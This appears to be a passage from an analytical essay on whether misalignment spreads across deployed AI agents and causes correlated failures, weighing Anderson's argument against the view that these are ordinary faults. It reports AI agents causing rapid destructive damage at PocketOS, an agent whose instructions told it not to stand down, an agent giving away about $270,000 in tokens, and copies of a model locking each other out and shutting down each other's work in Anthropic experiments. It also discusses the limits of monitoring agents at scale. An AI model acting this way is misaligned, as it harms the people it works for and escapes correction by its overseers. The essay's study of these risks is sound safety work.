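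How easily bad behaviour spreads between agents is also in dispute. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the risk easy to reduce at present. Anderson cites their work but suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. That could be right, but Anderson could say the same after any reassuring experiment. The objection would be more convincing if Anderson described what a realistic simulation should contain and what result would count against the worry.

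Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models had no dangerous coherent goals and showed limited context-dependent misalignment. Anderson finds the company's August report broadly reasonable about present risk but thinks it underestimates widespread correlated failures. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* says that, apart from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, AI companies haven't explicitly discussed misalignment spreading while models are in use.

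Another objection is that a trigger has to reach many agents before anyone notices it. The mismatched credentials at PocketOS were in one company's systems, and the character file with the instruction not to stand down belonged to one operator. Similar faults surely exist elsewhere, but agents would encounter them on different days and with different permissions. When agents share a model, its developer can also correct the behaviour for every user at once. That helps if the failure builds up over weeks, but much less if the damage takes nine seconds, as it did at PocketOS.

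Anderson's general point is better supported than any estimate of how large the effect is. The lack of a lasting goal doesn't limit how many copies can fail together, and Anthropic's experiments show that copies often act alike. But those experiments mostly concern names, stories and games, so they don't show that a million working agents would make the same destructive choice. Anderson agrees that correlated failures are less dangerous than schemers that deliberately coordinate.

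### Are these just ordinary faults?

The opposing view is that none of this needs a new kind of explanation. The agents had permissions they didn't need, the companies lacked good backups, and the models made mistakes that better models make less often. Much of the evidence supports this view. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most harms in their collection were minor or easy to repair, partly because agents still work mainly with code and data. No agent in METR's list took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

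There are expensive exceptions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent managing a cryptocurrency project's funds that gave tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for only a small sum. The token's price then fell by 60%. A payment limit would have prevented most of that loss, so even this case fits the ordinary explanation fairly well.

Newer models have also become better at resolving conflicts with other agents. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed sabotage and began to lock each other out or shut down each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making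 peace, and a capable agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. If a new model fails 90% less often but people use it twenty times as much, the total doubles. An ordinary fault can also be a large one. A bad update to conventional software can break every computer that installs it, which is also a correlated failure. An agent's fault can be harder to find than a conventional bug, because the same prompt may cause it only once in a thousand attempts.

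The opposing view is strongest on what to do about failures, because limits on access, like those Replit added, work even if nobody knows the failure rate or foresaw the situation. But they help little when the agent's job is itself the risky action, such as emailing charities or publishing a blog. A person could check each message before it goes out, but at one a minute would get through only about 100,000 in a working year. Checking a billion a year would take about 10,000 people, so in practice a company has to choose which messages to check, and past incidents are among the few guides it has.
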